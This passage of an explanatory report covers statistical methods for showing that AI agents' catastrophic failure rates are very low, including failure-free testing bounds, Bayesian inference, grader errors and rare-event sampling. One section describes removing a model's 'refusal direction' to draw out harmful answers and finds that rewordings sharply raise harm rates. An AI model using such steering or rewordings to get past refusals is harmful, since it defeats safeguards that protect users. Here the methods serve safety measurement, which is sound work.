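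The cloud company can get some of the benefit before that research is done by storing backups on a system that blocks all deletions for 30 days, no matter who requests them. It can do this even though it can't prove that its agent will never try to delete a backup. Conventional engineers can examine the system without understanding the model.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most people who build risk models for AI assume the quantities in them are independent, and consider this assumption rarely justified. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. Touzet and colleagues make the same criticism of published estimates.

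A Bayesian network can include such relations. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each effect that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. For the cloud company, "mislabeled database" would have arrows to the agent's deletion, the permission check and the backup. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for setting limits on risk. The tables are hard to fill in, since an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2^10 = 1,024 probabilities.

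Assessors can model only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their total is often closer to a lower bound on the risk, but they need an upper bound to show that a system stays within a limit. They also can't compare their results with past catastrophes, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened.

### Where the numbers come from

Some inputs to these models come from tests and incident records, but a lot rests on expert judgment.

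Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. The experts estimated this for each part of an attack, discussed their estimates and then revised them. The researchers also put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five experts with different backgrounds.

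The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying such estimates compounds the gaps, so two quantities that are each 70% too low give a product 11 times too low. The human and model estimates of total risk differed more than tenfold in some cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

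Human experts also disagree with each other. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared language models with two panels of experts who had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by only 5.0.

A gap of 16.6 percentage points would matter a great deal to the cloud company. If one panel put the common-cause share at 5% and another at 21.6%, the agent's target would be 1.7 × 10^-8 under the first estimate and 4.5 × 10^-9 under the second.

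Lorenz and Fritz make a reasonable case for using models as forecasters. A traditional panel takes months, but a company can question a model again whenever its system changes. They also checked the models' accuracy by asking them to predict how well various AI agents had done on cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The simulated experts' plausible ranges were less reliable, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

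An error of five percentage points is small when the true value is 50%, but an estimate with that much error can't distinguish a safeguard that misses 1% of catastrophic actions from one that misses 6%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes other checks, such as whether the simulated experts expect more harm from more capable attackers, though a forecaster could pass that check and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

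Agreement among simulated experts is also weak evidence, because their answers depend on the model they share. In one comparison by Lorenz and Fritz, different personas on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 after discussion. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one opinion than to five. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the forecasters are the same kind of system as the one they are assessing.

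The disagreement is wider, in relative terms, for the largest risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models give a median probability of 6% that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their estimates range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and human experts who answered a similar question gave 2%. The institute defends its use of models by pointing out that one of them matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. Jackson and colleagues note, however, that the benchmark hasn't covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

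Some critics doubt that breaking a risk into steps helps at all. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if asked directly about the yearly harm. The commenter may be right when every step is a guess, because errors multiply along a long chain. Murray and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts can find exactly where they disagree if they estimate each step separately, but not if they give only a single total.

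Estimating each step separately seems clearly better for the cloud company, because it can measure some of the steps. It can issue a thousand deliberate deletions on copies of its systems and count how many get past the check and the backup. An expert estimating the total probability directly would have to tell 10^-9 from 10^-8 by intuition. The agent's own rate of catastrophic actions is harder to estimate, and the company has to get it from the agent's behavior, because nobody has shown that people or models can guess whether it is one in 10 million tasks or one in 60 million.

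## How much failure-free testing is enough

The most direct way to estimate the agent's own rate is to run it on test tasks and count its catastrophic actions. The agent's target was 10^-7 such actions per task, assuming safeguards that miss 1% of them. An agent that meets this target would rarely fail in any test of ordinary size, so the company has to work out what it can conclude from a test without failures.

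### The rule of three

The 95% confidence bound after n independent tasks without a failure is the failure rate p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works even for small tests, giving a bound of 30% after ten clean tasks, when the exact bound is 26%. After ten thousand clean tasks the bound is 3 × 10^-4, which would still allow the cloud agent 3,000 catastrophic actions a year.

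To show a rate of 10^-7, the company needs 30 million representative tasks without a failure, or three years of the agent's normal work. The target of 1.7 × 10^-8, which allowed for causes that make the agent and its safeguards fail together, takes almost 18 years, and 10^-9 takes 300 years.

| Rate to show | 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 6,900 tasks | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
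| 10^-7 | 6.9 million | 23 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1.7 × 10^-8 | 41 million | 135 million | 176 million | 271 million |
| 10^-9 | 690 million | 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of failure-free tasks required, while making the target failure probability ten times lower always requires ten times as many.

A test that allows no failures is hard on good agents. If the true rate is 5 × 10^-8, half the target, the agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million tasks cleanly. The company can allow a few failures if it runs more tasks. The exact binomial bound after k failures is the value of p that solves

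Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. For rare failures, the solution is about 3.0/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed to show 10^-7 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5 × 10^-8 | Chance of passing at 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47 million | 31% | 92% |
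| 2 | 63 million | 39% | 97% |

The company has to choose the row before testing starts, and it can't keep retesting until a version passes. A version whose rate is exactly 10^-7 passes 5% of the time, so if the company tests ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### The classic case against relying on tests

Engineers faced numbers like these before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10^10 hours, over a million years, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure, and the equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

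Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of extrapolating from how failure rates fall as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as long as testing a single extremely reliable program.

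Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should reassure an observer who starts with no opinion. After t₀ tasks without a failure, such an observer should expect to see another t clean tasks with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 30 million clean tasks, the cloud company could be 75% sure of getting through the next 10 million, but only 50% sure of getting through the next 30 million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development methods, mathematical proofs and combinations of evidence. These all help, but they concluded that none could establish failure rates as low as 10^-9 for complex software.

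Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's limit of 10^-9 excludes software faults. Regulators instead rely on how manufacturers develop and check software. According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the main aviation standard, DO-178. That record is impressive, although it might not count software that correctly followed a bad specification. Developers of language models have no training process with a comparable record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, yet accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

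The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars sometimes kill people, measuring their death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a developer needs 11 billion miles of testing for an 80% chance of showing it.

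Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). They drove those miles in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. At the average human rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is below the human average. Common events need far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which about 50 million miles were enough to compare rates of 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles.

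### Which premises still hold for agents

These arguments assume that tests run at roughly the speed of real use and on few copies, an assumption that is much weaker for software agents. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers can measure extreme reliability in a system that acts rarely in use but runs quickly in tests. They calculated that testing would take 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They considered this case unusual and warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

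Parallel testing further weakens the premise that enough failure-free testing would take too long. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. For AI algorithms, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring exposure in calls to the algorithm instead of calendar time. A company can make those calls as fast as its computers allow.

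Suppose a simulated task takes the cloud agent two minutes and costs ten cents. Ten thousand copies would finish 30 million tasks in about four days, for $3 million. That is expensive, but it makes testing the 10^-7 target directly feasible. Testing the 10^-9 limit directly would require three billion tasks, which would take the same copies 14 months and cost $300 million. The expected loss at that limit is only $200,000 a year, so it would make no sense for the company to run that test. Sampling methods that concentrate on likely failures can reduce the number of tests needed.

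Butler and Finelli's main calculations also treat the software as a black box, so testers learn only whether each run failed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that combines random tests with logical analysis of a program's code. The analysis proves that some groups of inputs are safe, and the tests concentrate on the rest. When failures were confined to a few groups, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than random testing alone.

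The company can analyze the ordinary software around a large language model this way, though nobody can analyze the model itself. If the company can prove that the permission system lets the agent delete live data in only 1% of tasks, the agent could fail in one in 10 million of those tasks and still meet the overall limit of 10^-9. The company would then need 30 million failure-free tests on those tasks, instead of three billion across all tasks. This looks like one of the better ways to make a strict limit testable, and it requires no new statistics.

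Other requirements apply to agents at least as much as to older software. The tests have to resemble real use, and it is doubtful that they do when a model may recognize that it is being tested. The system also has to stay the same, so each retrained version may need its own test of 30 million tasks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program.

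Agents also lack the safety margins of mechanical engineering. An engineer can load a beam with twice the weight it will carry and infer that it is safe under the normal weight. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no such scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. The same seems true of language models, since an ordinary rewording of a prompt can strongly affect their behavior.

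Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. The same is true of the cloud agent, because the company can directly test a target of 10^-7 but not one of 10^-9.

### What earlier evidence can add

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% in the rule of three means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a failure-free test. It is not the probability that the agent meets its target. To calculate that probability, the company also has to state what it believed about the agent's failure rate before the test.

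Bayesian updating combines prior confidence with test results. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible failure rate by the chance of the observed results at that rate, then rescales the products so they add up to one. In a simple version, prior confidence counts as b imaginary failure-free tasks, and after n real ones the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(b + n).

An engineer who starts with no opinion and sees 10 million clean tasks gets a bound of 3 × 10^-7 on the failure probability, which misses the target. A colleague whose prior confidence is equivalent to having already seen 100 million clean tasks gets 2.7 × 10^-8 after the same test, but that bound was already 3 × 10^-8 before it, so the test added almost nothing. In the mailing-list discussion, Strigini defended interpreting road tests this way, arguing that nobody develops a car without precautions that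 justify some confidence in advance. Strigini added that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

Few engineers could defend a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement from the assessor, such as being 80% confident that the rate is below 10^-3. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable conclusion.

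Suppose the cloud company's engineers are 90% confident that the agent's rate is at most 10^-8, and want to be 95% confident that it is below 10^-7. The least favorable prior puts the 90% exactly at 10^-8, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 10^-7, where an agent that misses the target has the best chance of passing. After n clean tasks, the confidence is

0.9 e^(−n/10^8) / (0.9 e^(−n/10^8) + 0.1 e^(−n/10^7)).

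This reaches 95% after 8.3 million tasks, compared with 30 million under the rule of three.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10^-8 | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in 10^-7 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | none |

The result depends just as much on what the engineers are confident about. If they are 90% confident only that the rate is at most 10^-7, no number of clean tasks will raise their confidence, because the least favorable prior puts all the probability at 10^-7 or immediately above it, and engineers cannot distinguish those rates by testing.

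If the agent fails during the test, the method becomes even more sensitive to the assessor's assumptions. The assessor must then also state a lowest possible failure rate, because a near-perfect agent would almost never have failed. One failure in 8.3 million tasks cuts the confidence from 95% to 17% if that lowest rate is 10^-9, and to 0.02% if it is 10^-12. The engineers probably have no good reason to prefer either rate.

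*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible, but that confidence is hard to earn. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all m of its past uses, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next use to succeed with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), so 90% requires eight successes. For the cloud company, a success would be an earlier version whose failure rate was at most 10^-8, and demonstrating that rate for a single version takes 300 million failure-free tasks.

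*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of the conservative method that use safe operation before a change to the system to support claims about safety afterwards. One of them assumes that the change was an improvement. That may be reasonable for a corrected line of code, but after retraining a language model, the company still needs to find out whether the model improved.

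### Tests that resemble each other

The rule of three also assumes that every test is an independent chance to see a failure. A company that needs 30 million tests is unlikely to write 30 million different ones. It might instead write 3,000 scenarios and run each 10,000 times.

Suppose one kind of situation in 10,000 confuses the agent, and it then destroys data 1% of the time. Its overall rate is 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6, ten times the target. Thirty million independent tests would reveal about 30 failures. But the chance that none of the 3,000 scenarios is of the confusing kind is

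(1 − 10^-4)^3,000 ≈ 74%,

and in that case the agent passes no matter how often the company repeats them.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent tests that such a set is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. In this example ρ is about 0.01, which sounds harmless. With 10,000 runs per scenario, though, the 30 million tests are worth only about 300,000, and the 95% bound rises from 10^-7 to 10^-5. If the company instead wrote three million scenarios and ran each ten times, the tests would be worth about 27.5 million. Its money is therefore better spent on new scenarios than on repeats, even if a language model has to write most of them. Scenarios from one model may resemble each other too, so the number of files isn't necessarily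 the number of different situations.

Tests can also depend on each other if earlier ones leave behind changes that affect later ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) treats independence as reasonable when the software is rarely used and both it and its surroundings effectively reset between uses. The cloud company can restore a clean copy of the simulated system before every task, and should also erase any notes the agent keeps. For assessors who still doubt independence, the paper provides a conservative bound that allows for dependence.

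A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that dependence between tests sometimes makes little difference but can also make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. In some cases a failure-free record even lowers confidence, because a long run of identical results may indicate that the tests were nearly identical.

### Graders that make mistakes

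Somebody or something has to decide whether each of the 30 million tasks ended in a catastrophic action. Suppose the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless tasks. It then flags a share

r = s p + f (1 − p)

of all tasks. If the agent's true rate is 10^-6 and the grader's false-alarm rate is 10^-4, there are about 100 false alarms for each true failure. In 30 million tasks, a grader that misses nothing would flag about 3,000 harmless tasks and 30 real failures. Taken at face value, the count would make the agent look 100 times worse than it is.

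If the company knows s and f, it can solve for the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

This correction works well when failures are about as common as false alarms, but it breaks down when they are much rarer. The number of false alarms varies by chance, typically by about √3,000 ≈ 55, which is more than the 30 failures the company wants to detect. For the failures to stand out by twice the typical variation, the company needs

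n > 4f / p²

tasks. That is 400 million for a rate of 10^-6 and 40 billion for 10^-7.

The company would also have to know f very precisely. If it measures f on a million tasks that it knows to be harmless, the grader will flag about 100 of them, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20% either way. That is 2 × 10^-5, or 20 times the rate the company is trying to measure, so the formula may give a negative failure rate. If s equals f, the formula fails completely because the grader's flags contain no information.

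It is much better to have people check the flagged tasks. Careful reviewers can manage three thousand cases and remove nearly all the false alarms, but they never see the failures the grader missed. If they confirm no failures, the 95% bound is 3/(sn), where s is the share of failures the grader catches and n is the number of tasks. The number of tasks needed therefore rises from 30 million to 37.5 million if the grader catches 80% of failures, and to 300 million if it catches only 10%. The company can estimate s by planting failures in the records, but planted failures may be easier to notice than real ones.

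*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) deals with missed failures more cautiously. It adds the share of wrongly labeled test cases to the measured failure rate, as if every wrong label hid a failure. In the paper's example, a car's camera system has to overlook fewer than 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence. In a test with 100,000 images, it must overlook fewer than 149 signs if all the labels are right, but fewer than 64 if 0.1% of them may be wrong. But with this method, no test can demonstrate a failure rate below the rate of labeling errors. With a labeling error rate of 10^-4, the cloud company could never demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-7.

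The cloud company can detect failures more easily than a developer who has to judge whether a text is toxic. It knows which databases are live in a simulation, and an ordinary program can compare them before and after each task. The program should make very few errors in detecting immediate deletions, but it could miss delayed damage, such as a changed setting that makes the backups expire three weeks after the test ends. The company could let each simulation continue for a simulated month, but 30 million tasks would then take much longer than four days.

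## Sampling methods that find rare failures faster

In a test of 30 million ordinary tasks, nearly every task goes well and reveals almost nothing about failures. The company would learn more per task if failures were common in its tests, as long as it could still work out how rare they are in actual use.

### From a search to a rate

Red teams, people or programs that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, find failures quickly. Suppose a red team writes 10,000 tasks for the cloud agent, and the agent deletes a live database in 40 of them. Those failures help whoever has to fix the agent, but 0.4% isn't its failure rate in deployment, because the team wrote tasks it expected to go wrong. Eshra and colleagues point out that such searches show where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failures are.

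The company can recover the rate if it knows how strongly its search favored each case. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in normal use, and let h(x) be 1 if the case ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then p = Σ P(x) h(x). The company draws its tests from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

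p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x).

So the company can draw n cases from Q, give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and average:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) h(x_i).

Importance sampling draws test cases from a proposal distribution that makes failures more common, then weights each failure to correct for the change. If the proposal makes a failure 1,000 times more likely, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that occurs in normal use.

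The possible saving is large. With plain sampling, the relative error of an estimated failure rate is about √((1 − p)/(np)). At a rate of 10^-4, an error of 10% takes about a million runs, which yield about 100 failures. Now take a proposal that fails one time in ten and gives every failure the same weight, 10^-3. The estimate is a thousandth of the observed share of failures, so the company only has to measure a share of 10% to within a tenth of its value:

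n = (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1²) = 900 runs.

An even better proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur among real failures. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

Grader mistakes can still distort the estimate when using importance sampling. In the example with 900 runs, a typical harmless case has a weight of about 1.1. If the grader wrongly flags one, the estimate rises by 1.1/900, or about 0.0012, which is 12 times the true rate. But the grader would flag only about 90 cases, so people can check them all by hand.

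### Steering a model toward harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to one fixed request are harmful. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often.

To make the copy, they ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) over each set. The difference between the two averages is a "refusal direction". Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

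Removing too much of it is counterproductive, because a heavily altered copy writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write. A few answers then get far larger weights than the rest and dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next word and switching to the original after the first part of the answer. They tried combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that came closest to the ideal proposal.

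For requests with a harm probability around 10^-4, 500 answers were enough for a usable estimate. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, a useful reduction, though far below the factor of about 1,100 in the idealized example. The finding that Llama-3.1-8B eventually answered 74.0% of harmful requests, up from 1.6% on a single try, had required more than three million answers from that model alone.

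The evidence for this accuracy covers only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harm. Even the reference values are rough near the bottom of the range, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are much smaller. One, for a request to Phi-4, is 5 × 10^-12, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

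Each estimate also applies to only one wording. When a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 1.3 × 10^-7. For the rewording "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it is 0.28, about two million times higher. Plain sampling supports the high estimates. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when the researchers replaced each request with its highest-estimate rewording.

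To get a failure rate for actual use, a company would have to combine such estimates across the requests people send, including ones it has never seen. It would also need access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, which is quite different from how an agent works.

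### Learning which inputs cause errors

The proposal can also change the inputs rather than the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school mathematics problems. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template could produce about 100,000 problems. They tested three small models on these problems and defined the failure rate over all versions of a template, weighted equally. To reduce the effect of random slips, they had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

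The remaining errors clustered strongly. In a template about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. The model handled most other fractions but repeatedly got 84 × 2/7 wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had similar trouble with 35 × 43.

Kim and colleagues found these clusters with the cross-entropy method, an established technique that builds a proposal in rounds. The first round draws problems evenly. The method then keeps only the failures, weights each by P/Q, and calculates the share of the total weight that belongs to each value of each blank. The next proposal moves a tenth of the way toward those shares, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

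The juggling template has 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 3.2%. If it accounts for 82% of the failures, its probability rises to 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 82% = 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten. At the end, Kim and colleagues mix 10% to 50% of the original distribution back in to prevent problems from becoming too unlikely and weights from becoming very large.

The best result was a 156-fold reduction in the number of problems needed, for Gemini on a template about harvesting fruit. No other combination of model and template reached a factor of 18, and a few showed no gain. The gain also depended on the number of votes. When Gemini answered each fruit problem 4 times instead of 16, the factor fell from 156 to about 1. With four answers, no gain on any template exceeded a factor of 6.4. An agent usually does a task once, so these smaller gains are probably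 a better guide to what the cloud company could expect from this method.

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues knew the true failure rates because they worked from stored answers. They calculated the gains for the best settings, counting only those whose confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. A company testing a new agent wouldn't know the true rate, so it couldn't select its settings this way.

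The larger problem is that the method can improve its proposal only after a round that contains failures. Kim and colleagues excluded nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because they had found no failures among 100,000 problems. "Five nines" in the title means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 10^-5, but the lowest rate they estimated was 1.7 × 10^-4. The method therefore reduced the testing needed to measure rates that plain sampling could also have measured. That is useful for comparing models, and on one template it separated two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. It doesn't help with an agent that has no failures in the first 100,000 tests.

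The cloud company could sometimes do better by using what it already knows about which tasks are risky. In the earlier example, similarly named databases appear in one task in a million, and the agent deletes the live one in a thousandth of those cases. This adds 10^-9 to the agent's failure rate, or 1% of its target of 10^-7. Suppose the company makes half of its test tasks of this kind. The agent then fails about once in 2,000 tests, and each failure has a weight of 10^-6 / 0.5 = 2 × 10^-6. The company can estimate the contribution to within 10% with about 200,000 tests, whereas plain sampling would need 100 billion. At ten cents each, the 200,000 tests would cost $20,000.

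The method needs no access to the model's internals, and its estimate applies to the company's real mix of tasks. But the company has to know how common the dangerous tasks are. With 10 million tasks a year, it would see about ten dangerous ones, so its figure of one in a million could easily be off by a third. The estimated contribution would then be off by as much. The company also has to know that similar names are dangerous.

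### Raising the threshold step by step

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, can reach a rare failure without starting from any examples of it. It needs a measure of severity instead. The method splits the path to the failure into levels, each of which is fairly common among cases that have reached the level before:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × ... × P(failure, given the last level).

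Eshra and colleagues built a version for language models called RARETRAP, which only needs to send prompts and read responses. They mainly used it to estimate how often a model produces extremely long responses, which waste computing power. RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold at the length that the longest 10% of responses exceed. It then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts that passed. A changed prompt replaces the old one only if the new response also exceeds the threshold. The rule for proposing changes also keeps the prompts in proportion to their original probabilities. This gives 900 new prompts, which together with the 100 that passed form a sample of prompts that lead to long responses. The longest 10% of these responses set the next threshold, and the process repeats until the responses reach the target length.

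If there are six levels and one in ten samples passes each, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1^6 = 10^-6. The first level takes 1,000 queries and the other five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500. Plain sampling would need a million queries to see one failure on average, and 100 million to estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

The estimate from 5,500 queries is less precise than that. If the samples at each level were independent, the error would be about 9.5% per level and about 23% for all six combined. But each prompt is a slightly changed copy of another, so the real error is larger. Systematic errors are worse because they multiply across levels. If the true probability at each of the five later levels were 5% instead of the estimated 10%, the final estimate would be 32 times too high.

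Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Commercial model and reasoning setting | Response length | Estimated probability | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | at least 6,000 tokens | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | at least 20,000 tokens | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | at least 20,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10^-2 | 1,900 |

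With 3,700 plain queries, either version of Claude would have been expected to give only about one such response. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the maximum length, the model had used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

These probabilities have little to do with ordinary use. RARETRAP creates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The prompts are usually meaningless strings in several scripts, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. Eshra and colleagues describe their numbers as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. The open models always gave their most likely answer, so the prompt is the only source of randomness in their results. The commercial models used their default settings,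 so their answers varied too.

The estimated probability of a failure depends heavily on the choice of prompt distribution. The estimated probability that Qwen3.8-27B falls into extreme repetition is 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Both estimates can be correct because they describe different populations of prompts. In another test, increasing the number of random numbers from 200 to 400 raised the estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.04% to 1%. A company could still use one fixed distribution to compare two versions of its model, but it couldn't multiply the result by its number of users to predict incidents.

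Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling in four cases, and the estimates agreed well. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. The arithmetic in the six-level calculation is sound, but nobody has confirmed that RARETRAP is accurate at 10^-6.

### Long sequences of actions

The cloud agent may take 50 or 100 actions on one task, and importance sampling of its outputs is much harder over runs that long. If the proposal alters the model at every step, the weight of a whole run is the product of its steps' weights. Angell and colleagues give this formula for multi-turn conversations but did not test it.

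Small differences between steps accumulate quickly in such a product. Take the runs that end in failure, and suppose that the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.1 at each step, independently of the other steps. A typical step then changes the weight by only about a third in either direction. Over 100 steps the variances add up to 10. For weights whose logarithm follows a normal curve with variance s², the effective share of the sample is

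(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = e^(−s²),

which is e^-10 here, or about 0.005%. A hundred thousand failing runs would be worth about as much as five runs with equal weights. The estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the sample happened to include a few runs with enormous weights.

Altering the model for only a few steps can limit this, as Angell and colleagues did when they switched back to the original model partway through an answer. This works if the company knows where the decisive mistake happens. It's less useful if the agent misreads a label at step 12 and deletes the database at step 80.

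*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It runs many copies of the model, pauses them at checkpoints, and makes extra copies of the unfinished outputs that look most likely to end in failure. For the cloud agent, it might start with 1,000 runs, each representing a thousandth of the total probability. Suppose ten of them have opened a connection to a live database after 20 actions. The company replaces these ten with 500 copies, which share their combined probability of 0.01, so each copy counts for 2 × 10^-5. It thins out the other 990 runs to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. If five of the 500 favored copies later delete live data and none of the other runs do, the estimated probability of deletion is 5 × 2 × 10^-5 = 10^-4.

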